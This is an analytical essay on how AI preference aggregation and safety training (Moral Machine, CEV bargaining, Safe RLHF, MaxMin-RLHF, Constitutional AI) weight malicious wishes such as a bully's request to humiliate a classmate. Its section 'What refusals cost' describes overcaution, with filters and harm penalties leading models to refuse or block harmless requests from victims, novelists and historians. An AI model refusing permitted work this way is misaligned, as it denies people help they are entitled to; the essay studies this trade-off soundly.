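One proposal for self-driving cars would have left such judgements largely to the public. The Moral Machine, a website from the MIT Media Lab, asked visitors to choose which of two groups of people a self-driving car should kill when it had to kill one of them. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) used the answers of 1.3 million people to model society's preferences. When a car faced a dilemma, the system would combine those preferences by a voting rule and pick the winning option.

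*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) shows one way such a system can represent a person's views. It describes each outcome by a list of features, such as how many people die and whether they are pedestrians, and each person by a weight for every feature. Suppose one person assigns −1 to every death but adds 0.2 if the victim is a pedestrian. Five dead pedestrians then score −4 and five dead passengers −5, so this person would have the car hit the pedestrians. Someone who subtracts 0.2 for each pedestrian would have the car spare them, although both people want fewer deaths.

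If 55% of people held the first view and 45% the second, the average weight for pedestrians would be 0.02. A car that used the average would hit the pedestrians every time the numbers were equal. Similarly, strong training for reward makes a model almost always do what a narrow majority of raters prefers.

These preferences about whose death matters less are not malicious, since nobody in the example enjoys the deaths, but some of them are ugly. The survey's organisers reported in 2018 that participants strongly preferred to spare the young over the old, and also tended to spare people of higher social status. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) objects that such answers reflect the values and biases of the regions they come from. It argues that manufacturers would build those biases into cars without anyone having shown that the resulting choices were moral.

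Some later work treats votes as evidence about what is right. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) looks for voting rules whose results come closest to an approximate ethical truth, for uses such as setting priorities in kidney exchanges. Evidence about what is right is a better reason to count votes than respect for taste, but votes provide it only when people's mistakes tend to cancel out. If most voters share a prejudice against the old or the poor, adding more voters makes the wrong answer look more certain.

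An ethics commission appointed by the German transport minister took the opposite approach in 2017. Its rules for automated driving forbid any distinction by personal features, such as age or sex, when an accident is unavoidable. They allow programming that reduces the number of injuries overall, but do not let people who create traffic risks sacrifice people who have no part in creating them. The commission therefore gave no weight to a large class of preferences, malicious or not.

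Excluding some preferences requires a moral judgement, but the designers of the survey made one too. Participants could express a preference about age or status only because the designers had included those features in the dilemmas. Asking the public means that designers judge which questions to ask instead of which answers to accept, and it doesn't make a preference about another person's life the same kind of thing as a taste in films.

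### When the target is not in the total

The argument that Daniel's misery will usually outweigh the viewers' pleasure only works if his misery is included in the total, and most training data leaves it out. Without it, the clip changes the total by 0.01kN, which is positive for any k above zero, even with a single viewer. A discount alone therefore can't make the change negative. At k = 0 the change is zero, and some other consideration has to decide the matter.

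That consideration may be sympathy. Suppose that out of 1,000 viewers, 950 enjoy Daniel's humiliation by 0.01 each and 50 are sorry for him and lose 0.05 each. The pleasure totals 9.5 and the sympathy 2.5, so the clip is still chosen at full weight, though not at any k below about 0.26. The size of Daniel's own loss still makes no difference.

Arbital considers a similar case on a much larger scale, in which 90% of people, even after ideal reflection, would endorse a world where they had rights themselves but could create artificial people and hurt them. The victims would have no say, because CEV consults only living humans. Arbital accepts that fairness to the 90% would be a poor reason to grant their wish, since it would ignore fairness to the artificial people.

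In its remedy, the AI first works out what everyone would want, then whether the project's contributors would, on reflection, accept the result. The contributors can only approve or reject it. If they reject it, the AI starts again and leaves out the parts of people's wishes that would lead to action without any concern for others if given unchecked power. If the contributors reject the second result as well, the AI shuts down. Arbital argues that anyone who complains about being left out has already accepted that it is fine to act without regard for others. So although its author designed the scheme to keep the programmers' values out of the result, it still gives contributors a veto and applies something close to k = 0 to wishes that disregard others.

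### Bargaining with people who want harm

Exclusion can be abused, as the example of Todd and Jeff suggests, but counting every wish can give the most hateful people extra power. Cederborg found this problem in a version of CEV that settles disagreements by negotiation. It uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a parliament in which each person has a delegate. The delegates negotiate as if a lottery would decide the vote, so that anyone's wish might win. The lottery never takes place, but the prospect of it forces a majority to make concessions to minorities.

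A reader of Cederborg's post suggested an example in which four people want to share a cake, which is worth 1 to each of them, and a fifth is a sadist who wants to spank the others, which is worth −4 to each of them. If a lottery picked one person's wish to grant, each of the four would have a four in five chance of cake and a one in five chance of a spanking. The expected value is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4, or zero. They would therefore do no worse by giving the sadist the whole cake in return for leaving them alone. If he had only wanted the cake for himself, they would have had no reason to give him more than a fifth of it.

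Let f be the share of people who want harm, and let the harm be h times as bad for the others as their best outcome is good. If the others' best outcome is worth 1 to them and giving in completely is worth 0, the lottery is worth (1 − f) − fh, so they would give up at most f(1 + h) to avoid it. A group of the same size with ordinary selfish wishes can get at most f, so wanting to hurt others multiplies people's bargaining power by up to 1 + h. The table shows the results when 1% of people want harm.

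| Harm h, relative to the best outcome | Value of the lottery to the others | Most they would give up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no harm) | 0.99 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.98 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.89 | 11% |
| 50 | 0.49 | 51% |
| 100 | −0.01 | everything |

The last row is Yudkowsky's example. In a note he added to the Arbital entry in 2023, he accepted that Cederborg was right. He reasoned that if 1% of the population would genuinely prefer to create Hell for everyone else, and Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good, that 1% could take the entire future. He considered this more than enough reason not to use the lottery as a starting point.

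In Cederborg's original thought experiment, the others give up even more. A few fanatics believe that heretics deserve the worst punishment possible, and would trade a small chance of it for the certainty of a lesser one. The heretics' delegates agree to the lesser punishment because the alternative is so much worse. Even the lesser punishment can be horrific, as long as the AI can think of something far worse. Cederborg writes in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025) that the more harm someone wants to inflict, the more power he gets.

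The same post describes a different problem with adding up people's satisfaction. The audience example assumed that one unit of satisfaction means the same for Daniel as for a viewer. One way to make people comparable is to rescale everyone's scores so that they vary equally across all the options. Suppose there are a million options. An ordinary person finds half of them good and half bad, and after rescaling the gap between good and bad is 2. Bob wants exactly one option and finds the rest equally worthless. His scores hardly vary, so rescaling stretches the gap between his favourite and the rest to about 1,000, and he can outvote almost 500 people who hate his choice. A superintelligence would have vastly more than a million options, and Bob could outvote billions. Bob need not be malicious for this to happen, but if the one option he wants is a world full of suffering, the rescaled scores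 would favour it over what everyone else wants.

### What bounded utility would fix

Some people who replied to Cederborg thought the problem came from putting no limit on how heavily a bad outcome can count. With a limit, the fanatics can't keep gaining power by wanting worse punishments. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* makes the same argument about Pascal's mugging, in which a swindler gets money by naming a harm so enormous that even a tiny chance of it seems worth paying to avoid. Cederborg answered that one fanatic in a hundred, or even in a thousand, is not a tiny chance in this sense. The table supports him, because a limit of h = 100 would not help.

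A tighter limit would help a lot. If the worst outcome could be only as bad as the best one is good, h would be 1 and the haters could get at most twice their share. That would still reward malice, and one of the people who proposed the limit accepted that nobody should gain anything by wanting to hurt others. The limit also ignores some of the victims' suffering. In the audience example, capping Daniel's loss at 5 units would cut the audience needed to justify the clip from 1,000 viewers to 500. So although a cap weakens haters when people bargain, it strengthens them when a system adds up satisfaction.

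Another reply was that true fanatics are rare. If one person in 10,000 wanted harm and h were 100, the others would give up only about 1% of everything, although that would still be 101 times the haters' share. The same participant guessed that nobody would still want eternal torture after ideal reflection. Reflection might well remove some malice. Arbital gives the example of a man who wants revenge on a rival family until a long talk changes his mind. But nobody can check how far this would go. Cederborg answers that the extra power goes to whoever remains most determined to hurt others, however mild or rare such people are. That is correct, but a very small amount of extra power would not cause the catastrophe in his thought experiment.

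Refusing to give in to threats would not solve the problem. It deters people who threaten harm to get something else, since they have no reason to make threats that never succeed. But the fanatics want the harm for its own sake and would carry it out even if nobody offered them anything. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* admits that it has no good answer to them.

Changing the negotiation itself causes other problems. If the delegates ignore the lottery and decide by majority, a 51% majority that mildly wanted the other 49% to suffer could get its way. If the AI may only do things that make nobody worse off, no option is allowed, because among billions of people every option, including inaction, makes somebody worse off. Cederborg himself suggests giving people a say over wishes that concern them.

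The argument applies to an AI that nobody has built. One reader of the later post replied that developers are much more likely to build systems that follow the developers' own instructions than systems that serve all of humanity. Cederborg pointed out that the Arbital entry already assumes a more limited AI would come first, so building one might only delay the problem. Today's training has no delegates and no bargaining, so a rater gains no extra power by wanting cruelty. But users of a feed that learns from engagement can still gain influence by clicking more often.

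## How can training give such wishes less weight, or none?

A developer who wants to give malicious wishes less than full weight can't simply multiply them by a smaller k, because clicks and comparisons don't record motives. The available methods rely on what developers can observe, such as what a reply contains, how much raters disagree and who the raters are. Each method still gives the wish to see Daniel humiliated some weight, and somebody chooses that weight, often without thinking of it as a weight.

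### Instructions to raters and deleted comparisons

The simplest method is to tell raters to reject any reply that humiliates a named person. A rater who obeys votes against the cruel verse even if he would enjoy it, so whoever wrote the guidelines has set the weight of his wish at zero. Not many raters need to obey for this to work. Suppose 60 raters in 100 prefer the cruel verse to the mild tease. If 20 of the 60 follow the instruction, the cruel verse gets 40 votes, and a model trained at β = 10 writes it about 2% of the time instead of 98%. If only five follow it, the model still writes the cruel verse 88% of the time.

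Developers can also select raters who already judge as the guidelines do. For *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) started with about 200 candidates and kept the 70 who matched at least 90% of the researchers' answer key. The researchers then checked a tenth of every batch of labels and accepted the batch only if they agreed with at least 90% of the labels they checked. A candidate who sees no harm in mocking accents would probably fail such a test, but a candidate who shares Daniel's accent and notices an insult that the researchers missed might fail too. Dai and colleagues did not require full agreement, partly because that might have added their own biases to the data.

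Instructions to raters can raise the weight of a wish as well as lower it. The raters in this project ranked each pair of answers twice, once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a refusal should rank higher on harmlessness and a detailed answer higher on helpfulness. The helpfulness ranking therefore gives the user's wish full weight whatever the motive, and a separate step has to counteract it. Splitting the question did make the raters more consistent. They agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall verdict.

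Developers can also delete comparisons after raters have made them, and the effect depends on which ones they delete. If they remove only the 60 votes for the cruel verse, the remaining 40 all go against it, and the reward model learns that the verse always loses. If they remove the whole pair, the reward model learns nothing about the verse, because deleting the wish for cruelty adds nothing in Daniel's favor. A starting model that wrote the verse 99 times in 100 may then keep writing it. Filtering also had little effect when Han and colleagues' reward model learned to give refusals low scores.

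A filter strict enough to catch most cruelty will also catch much other text. Dai and colleagues called an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, which include hate speech and violence but also adult content and "Controversial Topics, Politics". They used the labels for training, not to delete answers. A developer who deleted every answer labelled unsafe would lose a good deal of war fiction, political satire and ordinary argument about abortion law.

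### A price on harm

Dai and colleagues trained two models on the two rankings. The reward model R scores how helpful a reply is. The cost model C scores how harmful it is, with positive numbers for harmful replies and negative numbers for harmless ones. The language model then has to solve a constrained problem:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] + d ≤ 0

Here E is the average over prompts and replies, and d is a margin that the developer chooses. With d = 3, the average cost must be −3 or lower. To train a model on this, the researchers turned the limit into a penalty:

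E[R] − λ × (E[C] + d)

The multiplier λ is the price of one unit of harm. Training alternates between improving the language model at the current price and adjusting the price by the rule

ln λ(new) = ln λ(old) + α × λ(old) × (E[C] + d)

where α sets the speed. If the average cost is above the limit, the last bracket is positive and the price rises. For example, with α = 0.04, a starting price of 1 and an average cost 5 units over the limit, λ goes to 1.22 after one step and 1.56 after two. It climbs faster the longer the model breaks the limit, because the old price is part of the rule. Once the average cost falls below the limit, the price falls too, and training goes back to pursuing helpfulness.

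Unlike k, which discounts the pupil's wish, the multiplier leaves the wish at full weight inside R and subtracts a cost from the total. This can turn the total against the verse even when Daniel isn't otherwise counted, because the cost stands in for his loss. The cost doesn't depend on motives, so it is the same for the thoughtless pupil and the bully. In the earlier example with three verses, the fitted reward was 0.27 for the cruel verse and 0 for the tease. If their costs were 2 and −2, the tease would win with any multiplier above about 0.07. The developer sets the limit, but the people who labelled the data decide what counts as a cost.

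Human labellers found that the share of harmful replies on the test prompts fell from 53% to about 2.5% over three rounds of this training. Human judges also found the final model more helpful than the original, a 2023 model called Alpaca-7B. Dai and colleagues compared their penalty weight, which changed during training, with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Fixed weights of 5 or more made the model harmless but less helpful, and weights of 0.5 or less made it helpful but more harmful. Weights of 1 and 2 also did worse than the changing weight. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) nevertheless proposes a fixed penalty. One advantage of a fixed weight is that the developer knows what it is. Cheng and colleagues used one in their work on news articles, where the publisher chooses how much polarisation should count against engagement. As they raised that weight, the articles became less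 polarising and also less engaging.

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that handle images as well as text, and reports gains of about 34% in both safety and helpfulness.

### Limits on the average and limits on the worst

Dai and colleagues originally wanted every reply to stay below the limit, which would give any harmful wish zero weight, however many people shared it. They limited the average instead because they could not guarantee the stricter limit with reinforcement learning. Under an average limit of zero, nine harmless replies with a cost of −2 each allow one reply with a cost of 18. The harmless replies to other people don't help Daniel. The remaining harmful replies will also tend to be the ones with the highest reward for their cost, which may be the ones that raters wanted most.

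In practice, a model may exceed even a limit on average cost. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee that the finished model meets this limit, and proposes one that holds with high probability. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the whole range of a model's costs with the range for its starting version, and lets the developer give the worst replies more weight. In the example of the ten replies, a developer who looked only at the worst tenth would see a cost of 18 instead of 0.

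They tested this on a small model, Qwen2.5-3B. The cost model rated 55% of the starting version's replies safe, and 93% after ordinary Safe RLHF. The table shows four of their seven versions. For the last column, another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged replies to HarmBench, a set of prompts written to provoke harmful answers. The remaining comparisons in that column were ties.

| Which replies count in the limit | Safe replies | Helpfulness against Safe RLHF | Less harmful / more harmful than Safe RLHF |
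|---|---|---|---|
| All equally | 92% | similar | 38% / 40% |
| One chosen point in the range | 88% | lower | 40% / 32% |
| Only the worst | 97% | lower | 29% / 25% |
| All, but worse ones much more | 96% | similar | 28% / 20% |

The percentages of safe replies come from the same cost model that steered the training, so they partly measure how well the training met its own target. The independent judge gave less favorable ratings. With only three runs of each version, several of the gaps in the last column could be noise. The rise from 55% to 93% is much larger than any gain from the refinements, although the refinements concern rare, severe harm, which a percentage of safe replies doesn't capture well.

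Two other papers apply the limit at different stages. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) handles several limits at once, for harms such as toxicity or privacy violations, and aims to keep the model within them even during training, while people judge experimental versions of it. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the trained model unchanged and weighs reward against harm while the model is writing. That could let whoever runs the model, rather than the company that trained it, decide how much weight harm gets.

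All these refinements depend on a cost model that learned what counts as harm only from its labellers' judgements. Dai and colleagues' final cost model agreed with their raters 86% of the time about whether an answer was safe. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses that cost model to measure harm, so those raters' judgements define harm in an experiment three years later. A verse about Daniel's accent probably counts as a stereotype or as offensive language. But the raters judged one answer at a time, and a paragraph about volcanoes is harmless under all 14 categories whichever dialect it is in. A cost model therefore can't be expected to detect that the reward model gives the dialect lower scores.

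### Caution where raters disagree

The forty raters who hate the cruel verse are outvoted, but their votes show that it is controversial. Siththaranjan and colleagues use such disagreement in distributional preference learning, which predicts a range of scores for each reply instead of a single score. One version predicts an average and a standard deviation, and another predicts a probability for each of a fixed set of scores. The developer then ranks replies by a low point in the range, such as the 1st percentile.

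Suppose the cruel verse has an average score of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, because raters are divided over it, while the tease has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. An ordinary reward model ranks the cruel verse higher. The 1% point lies about 2.33 standard deviations below the average, which is −3.65 for the cruel verse and −1.16 for the tease, so a cautious developer's model ranks the tease higher. This gives the people who object something close to a veto, whose strength the developer sets by choosing the point, but it does not identify malice or discount it.

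Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method in 2023 on the pooled helpfulness and harmlessness data, where an ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply higher for 25% of jailbreak prompts. Ranking by the 1% point cut this to 13% for the version with a fixed set of scores and to 20% for the other version. Accuracy on ordinary prompts fell only from 68% to 66%. The improvement came entirely from ranking by the 1% point. Without it, the two versions scored the harmful reply higher for 32% and 30.5% of jailbreak prompts, which was worse than the ordinary model.

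Anyone who objects has the veto, including bigots. If one rater in ten despises gay couples, the raters will disagree about a warm reply to a gay couple planning their wedding, and a cautious model will give it a lower score. If no rater objects to the cruel verse, there is no disagreement, so the model's caution doesn't help Daniel.

### Worst-off groups and juries

Training can also keep a majority from getting everything it wants by not averaging raters' preferences. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) assume that raters belong to a few hidden groups. Their algorithm alternates between guessing which group each rater belongs to and fitting a reward model to each group. The language model is then trained to maximise the score of whichever group is worst off. In their film review example, a majority of raters wanted positive reviews and a minority wanted short ones.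 A model trained on a single pooled reward wrote very positive reviews without regard to length.

In the example with three verses, the sixty valued the cruel verse at 2, the tease at 1 and the kind verse at 0, and the forty valued them at −6, 0 and 1. An ideally trained model would write the tease half the time and the kind verse the other half, which gives each group an average of 0.5. It would never write the cruel verse, because any use of it leaves the forty worse off. *MPO* (2025) relates max-min training to an ordinary weighted sum of the groups' rewards, except that the weights are set during training, always in favour of the group that is doing worst. No developer has to choose a k, but nobody controls it either.

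Max-min training favors the worst-off group, which is a problem if that group is malicious. Suppose 99 raters value a kind verse at 1 and a cruel one at −1, and one rater has the opposite values. A model trained on the average rating would never write the cruel verse. Max-min training treats the one rater as a group with the same claim as the 99, so the model writes the cruel verse half the time. The cruel wish gets more than the full weight it would have in an average. The fanatics in Cederborg's thought experiment gained power in a similar way, by being hard to satisfy. Max-min training therefore needs a separate rule about which groups qualify, and whoever writes that rule decides how much weight malicious wishes get.

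Chakraborty and colleagues define the groups as parts of the population that gives feedback, so max-min training can't protect people who aren't raters and aren't like any of them. It may also miss groups among the raters. Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that when each rater makes only one comparison, the data can't distinguish a population that is indifferent from one split into two groups with opposite preferences. Two comparisons per rater are enough under mild assumptions, so collecting slightly more data from each rater may matter more than the choice of algorithm.

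A jury can include people who would otherwise be missing from any data set. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) proposes that several people rank the replies to each prompt and that developers combine the rankings by a rule they have chosen openly. It starts from everyone the system will affect, including Daniel, and suggests that others could speak for small children and animals. Where a full jury is impractical, developers could train a model to predict how people with particular characteristics would rate a reply, then use its predictions for a representative set of jurors.

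The weakness of using predicted jurors is that the predictions may be wrong. Conitzer and colleagues expect prediction to work only for people like those in the training data, and Elle found that telling reward models to answer as a member of some group had almost no effect. A jury of real people costs more, but it can reach judgments the developer didn't expect.

Developers could also count some jurors' votes for more than others', as Conitzer and colleagues suggest for experienced raters. Suppose a developer discounts the votes of the sixty who prefer the cruel verse to the tease. At a weight of 0.8 the cruel verse still leads by 48 to 40, and a model trained at β = 10 writes it 86% of the time. At 0.5 it trails by 30 to 40, and the model writes it 5% of the time. A partial discount thus becomes nearly full weight or nearly none in the finished model, depending on whether each discounted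 vote counts for more or less than two thirds. The discount also applies whatever a juror's motive, so it penalises those who voted for the cruel verse because they thought it was funnier.

If jurors give scores instead of rankings, the rule for combining the scores matters too. Conitzer and colleagues imagine one juror who thinks a reply deserves 3 and two who give it 6. By reporting 0, the first juror can pull the average down from 5 to 4, but the median stays at 6 whatever he reports. Using the median would keep a bully on the jury from changing the result by exaggerating his pleasure, but the result also wouldn't reflect how much worse the verse is for Daniel than for anyone else.

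### Written principles

Raters' wishes get no weight if developers replace the raters' comparisons with written rules. The best-known method is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022 and Conitzer and colleagues summarise. A model drafts a reply, picks a principle from a list and revises the draft to fit it, usually several times. Developers train the model on the final versions. Then a model reads two replies together with some of the principles, and the probability it assigns to each reply becomes a label for the reward model.

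If one principle forbids ridiculing private individuals, the bully's wish gets no weight, and Daniel's protection does not depend on anyone's sympathy. The people who drafted the list set that weight, and the researchers who wrote the first such list admitted that they did so "in a fairly ad-hoc way", for research purposes. Principles can also conflict, as "Do what the user asks" and "Do not ridicule people" do over Daniel's verse. Unless the list ranks them, the weight depends on how the labelling model applies them. Conitzer and colleagues suggest treating each principle as a voter, with its own score for every reply and a separate, visible rule for combining the scores. Anyone who wanted to dispute the weight could then at least see it.

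Some recent training has the model reason about the rules before it answers. In OpenAI's version, called deliberative alignment, models learn the text of the company's safety policies and are trained to work out which parts apply to a request. A written policy can make exceptions that a single penalty for harm can't, for instance if Daniel himself has asked his friends for a rude verse at his leaving party. But the model can't check whether the pupil is telling the truth about this, and a bully can make the same claim. If a user admits to a bad motive, as the Reuters reporters did in their test prompts, a model that reasoned about a policy against humiliation could act on the admission, though users would soon learn not to mention their motives.

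Rules outside the model can also override what it learned from the reward signal, by blocking requests or finished replies. Dai and colleagues recommend such checks in addition to their own training method. X's January 2026 restrictions on Grok's public account were one such rule. A rule like this gives a wish no weight, however large the audience, but only when it detects the request.

### What refusals cost

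All these methods can make a model too cautious, which can hurt the people they are meant to protect. For example, Daniel might paste the verse into an assistant and ask for help with a complaint to the school. A filter that reacts to abusive words would block both him and the pupil.

Even a fairly accurate filter blocks many harmless replies when harmful ones are rare. Suppose one reply in 100 is harmful, and a developer uses a filter that is right 86% of the time, like the cost model above. Out of 10,000 replies, it blocks 86 of the 100 harmful ones and 1,386 harmless ones, or about 16 harmless replies for each harmful one. The real ratio would probably be lower, because the test data contained many borderline cases and few filters would block an answer about train times. Still, these mistakes would mostly affect novelists, historians, victims and anyone else who has a good reason to write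 about cruelty.

The experiments show the same trade-off between safety and helpfulness. Dai and colleagues found that high fixed penalties for harm made models safer but less helpful, and three of the seven versions that Chittepu and colleagues tested were less helpful than ordinary Safe RLHF.

People also tend to rate refusals lower, which is why reward models trained on helpfulness labels or on Meta's heart reactions sometimes gave appropriate refusals lower scores. These ratings show that a developer who trains on approval is working against its own limit on harm. But they cover only single replies, so they don't show that users abandon an assistant that refuses, or that users would want it to comply if they thought about the person who would be harmed.

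A limit on harm does not have to produce refusals, because the pupil would probably settle for the tease. Suppose the rewards are 0.27 for the cruel verse, 0 for the tease and −1 for a refusal, and the harm scores are 2, −2 and −3. Training maximizes the reward minus a multiplier times the harm score. With a multiplier of 0.5, the totals are −0.73, 1 and 0.5, so the model writes the tease. With a multiplier of 2, they are −3.73, 4 and 5, so the model refuses, because a refusal is slightly safer than a joke and harm now dominates the total. The multiplier should prevent this by falling once the average harm score is under the limit. But that average covers all prompts, so many dangerous requests about other things could keep the multiplier high enough that the pupil can't get even a harmless joke about Daniel.

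## What grounds are there for giving them no weight?

Rater guidelines, cost models and written principles all reduce the weight of the bully's wish, mostly without a stated reason. A developer who deliberately sets k to zero needs an answer to Hare, who would count the wish in full and expect Daniel's misery to outweigh it. The arguments for zero come from economics, law, political philosophy and machine learning, and they differ in which wishes they exclude.

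### Goodwill towards one person

In a 1977 article, Harsanyi argued that general goodwill is why people should care what others want and why they owe each other help. But no amount of goodwill towards the pupil could oblige anyone to help him hurt Daniel out of malice, so that wish gives him no claim on others. He keeps his standing in every other respect, and his wish for help with algebra still counts as much as anyone's.

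Someone who sides with Hare can accept the premise and reject the conclusion. On this view, goodwill towards the pupil gives some reason to be glad when he is pleased, whatever pleases him, but goodwill towards Daniel gives a much stronger reason not to write the verse. The two views agree when there is one bully and one victim, but they differ when the audience is large, because Hare adds up the audience's malicious pleasures while Harsanyi gives them no weight.

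Harsanyi also held that a person's own wants are the final test of what is good for him. The political theorist de Vita, in *Individual preferences and social justice*, argues that he cannot hold this and correct people's wants. De Vita mainly targets another of Harsanyi's filters, which counts only the wishes people would have if they knew the facts and reasoned carefully. With that filter, a planner could start from the policy he likes and claim that it matches everyone's true wishes. Excluding malice is less open to this objection because it doesn't depend on any claim about what the bully really wants. A planner who excludes malice can accept that the humiliation would please the bully and deny only that others must provide it.

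Harsanyi needs both filters. His later paper *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* describes how an attitude can spread by accident. Someone with good reason to resent a bad teacher may come to resent a stranger with a similar accent, which makes no sense. A rater who marks Daniel down in this way would probably stop if he thought about it, so a filter for informed wishes would remove his preference, but it would not remove the malice of a bully who knows exactly what he is doing.

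A more formal difficulty comes from Harsanyi's own earlier work. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain that researchers who want an AI to add up everyone's preferences often appeal to a theorem he published in 1955. It says that if each person and the AI have consistent preferences over risky outcomes, and the AI never goes against what everybody prefers, then the AI's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs, including any malice. Suppose two feuding neighbours each ask for a cruel verse about the other, and each verse lowers its target's utility by 1 and raises the other neighbour's by 2. Two verses leave each neighbour 1 unit better off, but a total that ignores malice falls by 2. An AI with k = 0 would therefore refuse both verses, although both neighbours prefer two verses to none. Excluding malice means giving up the assumption that the AI respects unanimous preferences. This matters little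 in practice, because few people would agree to be humiliated in exchange for humiliating someone else.

### Russell's coefficient

The computer scientist Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, applies Harsanyi's exclusion to machines that learn what people want. For two people, Alice and Bob, he writes Alice's overall utility as

U_A = w_A + C_AB × w_B

where w_A and w_B are Alice's and Bob's own wellbeing, and the coefficient C_AB measures how much Alice cares about Bob's. If it is zero, she is indifferent to him. If it is negative, she gains when he does badly, so with a coefficient of −0.02 she gains 0.2 when his wellbeing falls by 10. Russell sides with Harsanyi on negative coefficients and thinks designers may cautiously depart from neutrality here. His slides for a talk, Russell (2019), in *Provably Beneficial AI*, state the rule as "Zero out negative-altruism preferences (sadism,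 pride/envy)".

Pride and envy are harder cases than sadism. In the book, both depend on the gap between the two people's wellbeing. If E and P measure how strongly Alice's envy and pride respond to that gap, her utility becomes

U_A = (1 + E + P) × w_A + (C_AB − E − P) × w_B

With C_AB at 0.1 and E and P both at 0.2, the coefficient on Bob's wellbeing is −0.3, even though Alice is mildly fond of him. She is competitive rather than malicious, but a machine that watched her take money from Bob would infer a negative coefficient, as it would for a sadist. If it ignored every preference with a negative coefficient, it would also ignore much of what people want from prizes and promotions. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) lists the preferences of "evil individuals" and the value people place on outranking others among the problems that still need research.

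Negative weights on other people's payoffs may be common. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) estimated these weights from people's choices and found them in a third of the people it studied. The paper treats this as a sign of spite or sadism, though it makes the inference of malice conditional on accepting that interpretation. About one in nine people put a negative weight on their own payoff, so some of the estimates may reflect confusion or noise. But if the estimates are even roughly right, a rule that sets every negative weight to zero would discard part of what a large minority of people want.

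### Counting some people twice

Russell's rule keeps every positive coefficient, and Dworkin thought that counting these was unfair too. When the formula is summed over a whole school, each pupil's wellbeing gets a weight of 1 plus the coefficients of everybody who cares about them. If nobody cares about Daniel either way, a girl with 30 friends who each care about her at 0.1 counts four times as much as he does, so the same humiliation is four times as bad when it happens to her. Counting malice has the opposite effect. If 50 people have a coefficient of −0.02 towards Daniel, his weight falls to zero, and with a 51st the total goes up when he suffers.

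Dworkin's deeper objection is that such a system makes a person's treatment depend on how much others like or despise him, and so fails to show everyone equal concern and respect. Mori (2026), in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, proves a theorem based on a similar idea. Its main assumption, individual sovereignty, is that when a choice affects only one person's situation, society defers to that person. Mori also assumes that individuals and society have consistent preferences over risky outcomes, and that nobody cares how their own luck coincides with other people's. It follows that society must maximise a weighted sum of what each person wants for themselves. If two options differ only in what happens to Daniel, society must rank them as Daniel does, whatever his classmates think. Other people's wishes about Daniel can affect only how much weight his own wishes get.

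Malice can still affect the result through that weight. Mori proposes that people's concern for each other should set the weights, so that Daniel's weight relative to a classmate's is the geometric mean of the ratios that each person would choose. Suppose that two people weigh the pupils equally and a third gives Daniel a thousandth of the classmate's weight. The geometric mean is the cube root of 1/1,000, which is 1/10, so one person's contempt cuts Daniel's relative weight by 90%. The proposal also assumes that everybody wishes everybody else at least slightly well, which rules out real sadists. A developer could give everyone equal weight instead.

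One drawback of sovereignty is that it rules out seatbelt laws, because they override what passengers choose for themselves. Mori also cites a 2026 result by Eden and Piacquadio that conflicts with sovereignty. If society must favour whatever raises everyone's utility, including the part that comes from wishes about others, then those wishes determine its choices almost entirely. The feuding neighbours are a small example of this conflict.

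The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart rejected the charge of double counting. When a man who never swims votes for a pool, he still has only one vote, and ignoring that vote because it is generous would treat him as less than an equal. Double counting is also an odd complaint about malice, because malice makes Daniel count less than once. Dworkin's case against malicious wishes therefore rests on equal respect. A developer can accept that part of his argument and still count sympathetic wishes, which are often Daniel's only protection in the data.

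### Harm to others

John Stuart Mill's harm principle, from *On Liberty* (1859), holds that society may use force or pressure against a person to prevent harm to others, but not merely for his own good. Applying it does not require adding up preferences. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, by Gabriel and colleagues, applies the principle to AI assistants, which should generally do what users want unless this would harm somebody else. An assistant that followed it would help plan a dangerous solo climb but decline to write the verse about Daniel.

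Mill was limiting the power that society may use against an unwilling person, and a refusal uses much less power than a law does. The pupil can still write his own verse. The assistant would also be doing part of the harm itself, so declining is more like staying out of a quarrel than policing one. As at k = 0, the number of people who would enjoy the verse doesn't matter. But Mill's principle doesn't depend on motive, so it applies to the thoughtless pupil as well as the bully. It doesn't apply to a man who privately gloats over news of his rival's failures, since his gloating hurts nobody.

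Mill did not count every loss as harm under his principle. Someone who wins a competitive examination benefits from the other candidates' disappointment, but Mill thought the losers had no right to be spared it. Similarly, a pupil who beats Daniel in the class election with a better speech, written with an assistant's help, has not harmed him in the relevant sense. The principle forbids only wrongful losses, so applying it requires another theory to determine which losses are wrongful.

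The setting matters too. In Mill's example, the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor should go unpunished when it appears in a newspaper, but may be punished when someone shouts it to an angry crowd outside a corn dealer's house. An assistant that writes a fierce paragraph about a local shopkeeper often cannot tell whether the user wants to publish it or stir up a crowd with it.

### A say over wishes about oneself

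To counter the extra bargaining power of people who want harm, Cederborg proposes giving each person some control over whether other people's wishes about them count. In one version, an AI acting for a group counts a wish about Daniel only if the wish is a form of concern for his wellbeing or if he would approve of counting it. Cederborg reasons that an AI built to do what a group wants will have aims that concern Daniel, and that Daniel would otherwise have no real influence over those aims. Cederborg considers such influence necessary for safety but far from sufficient.

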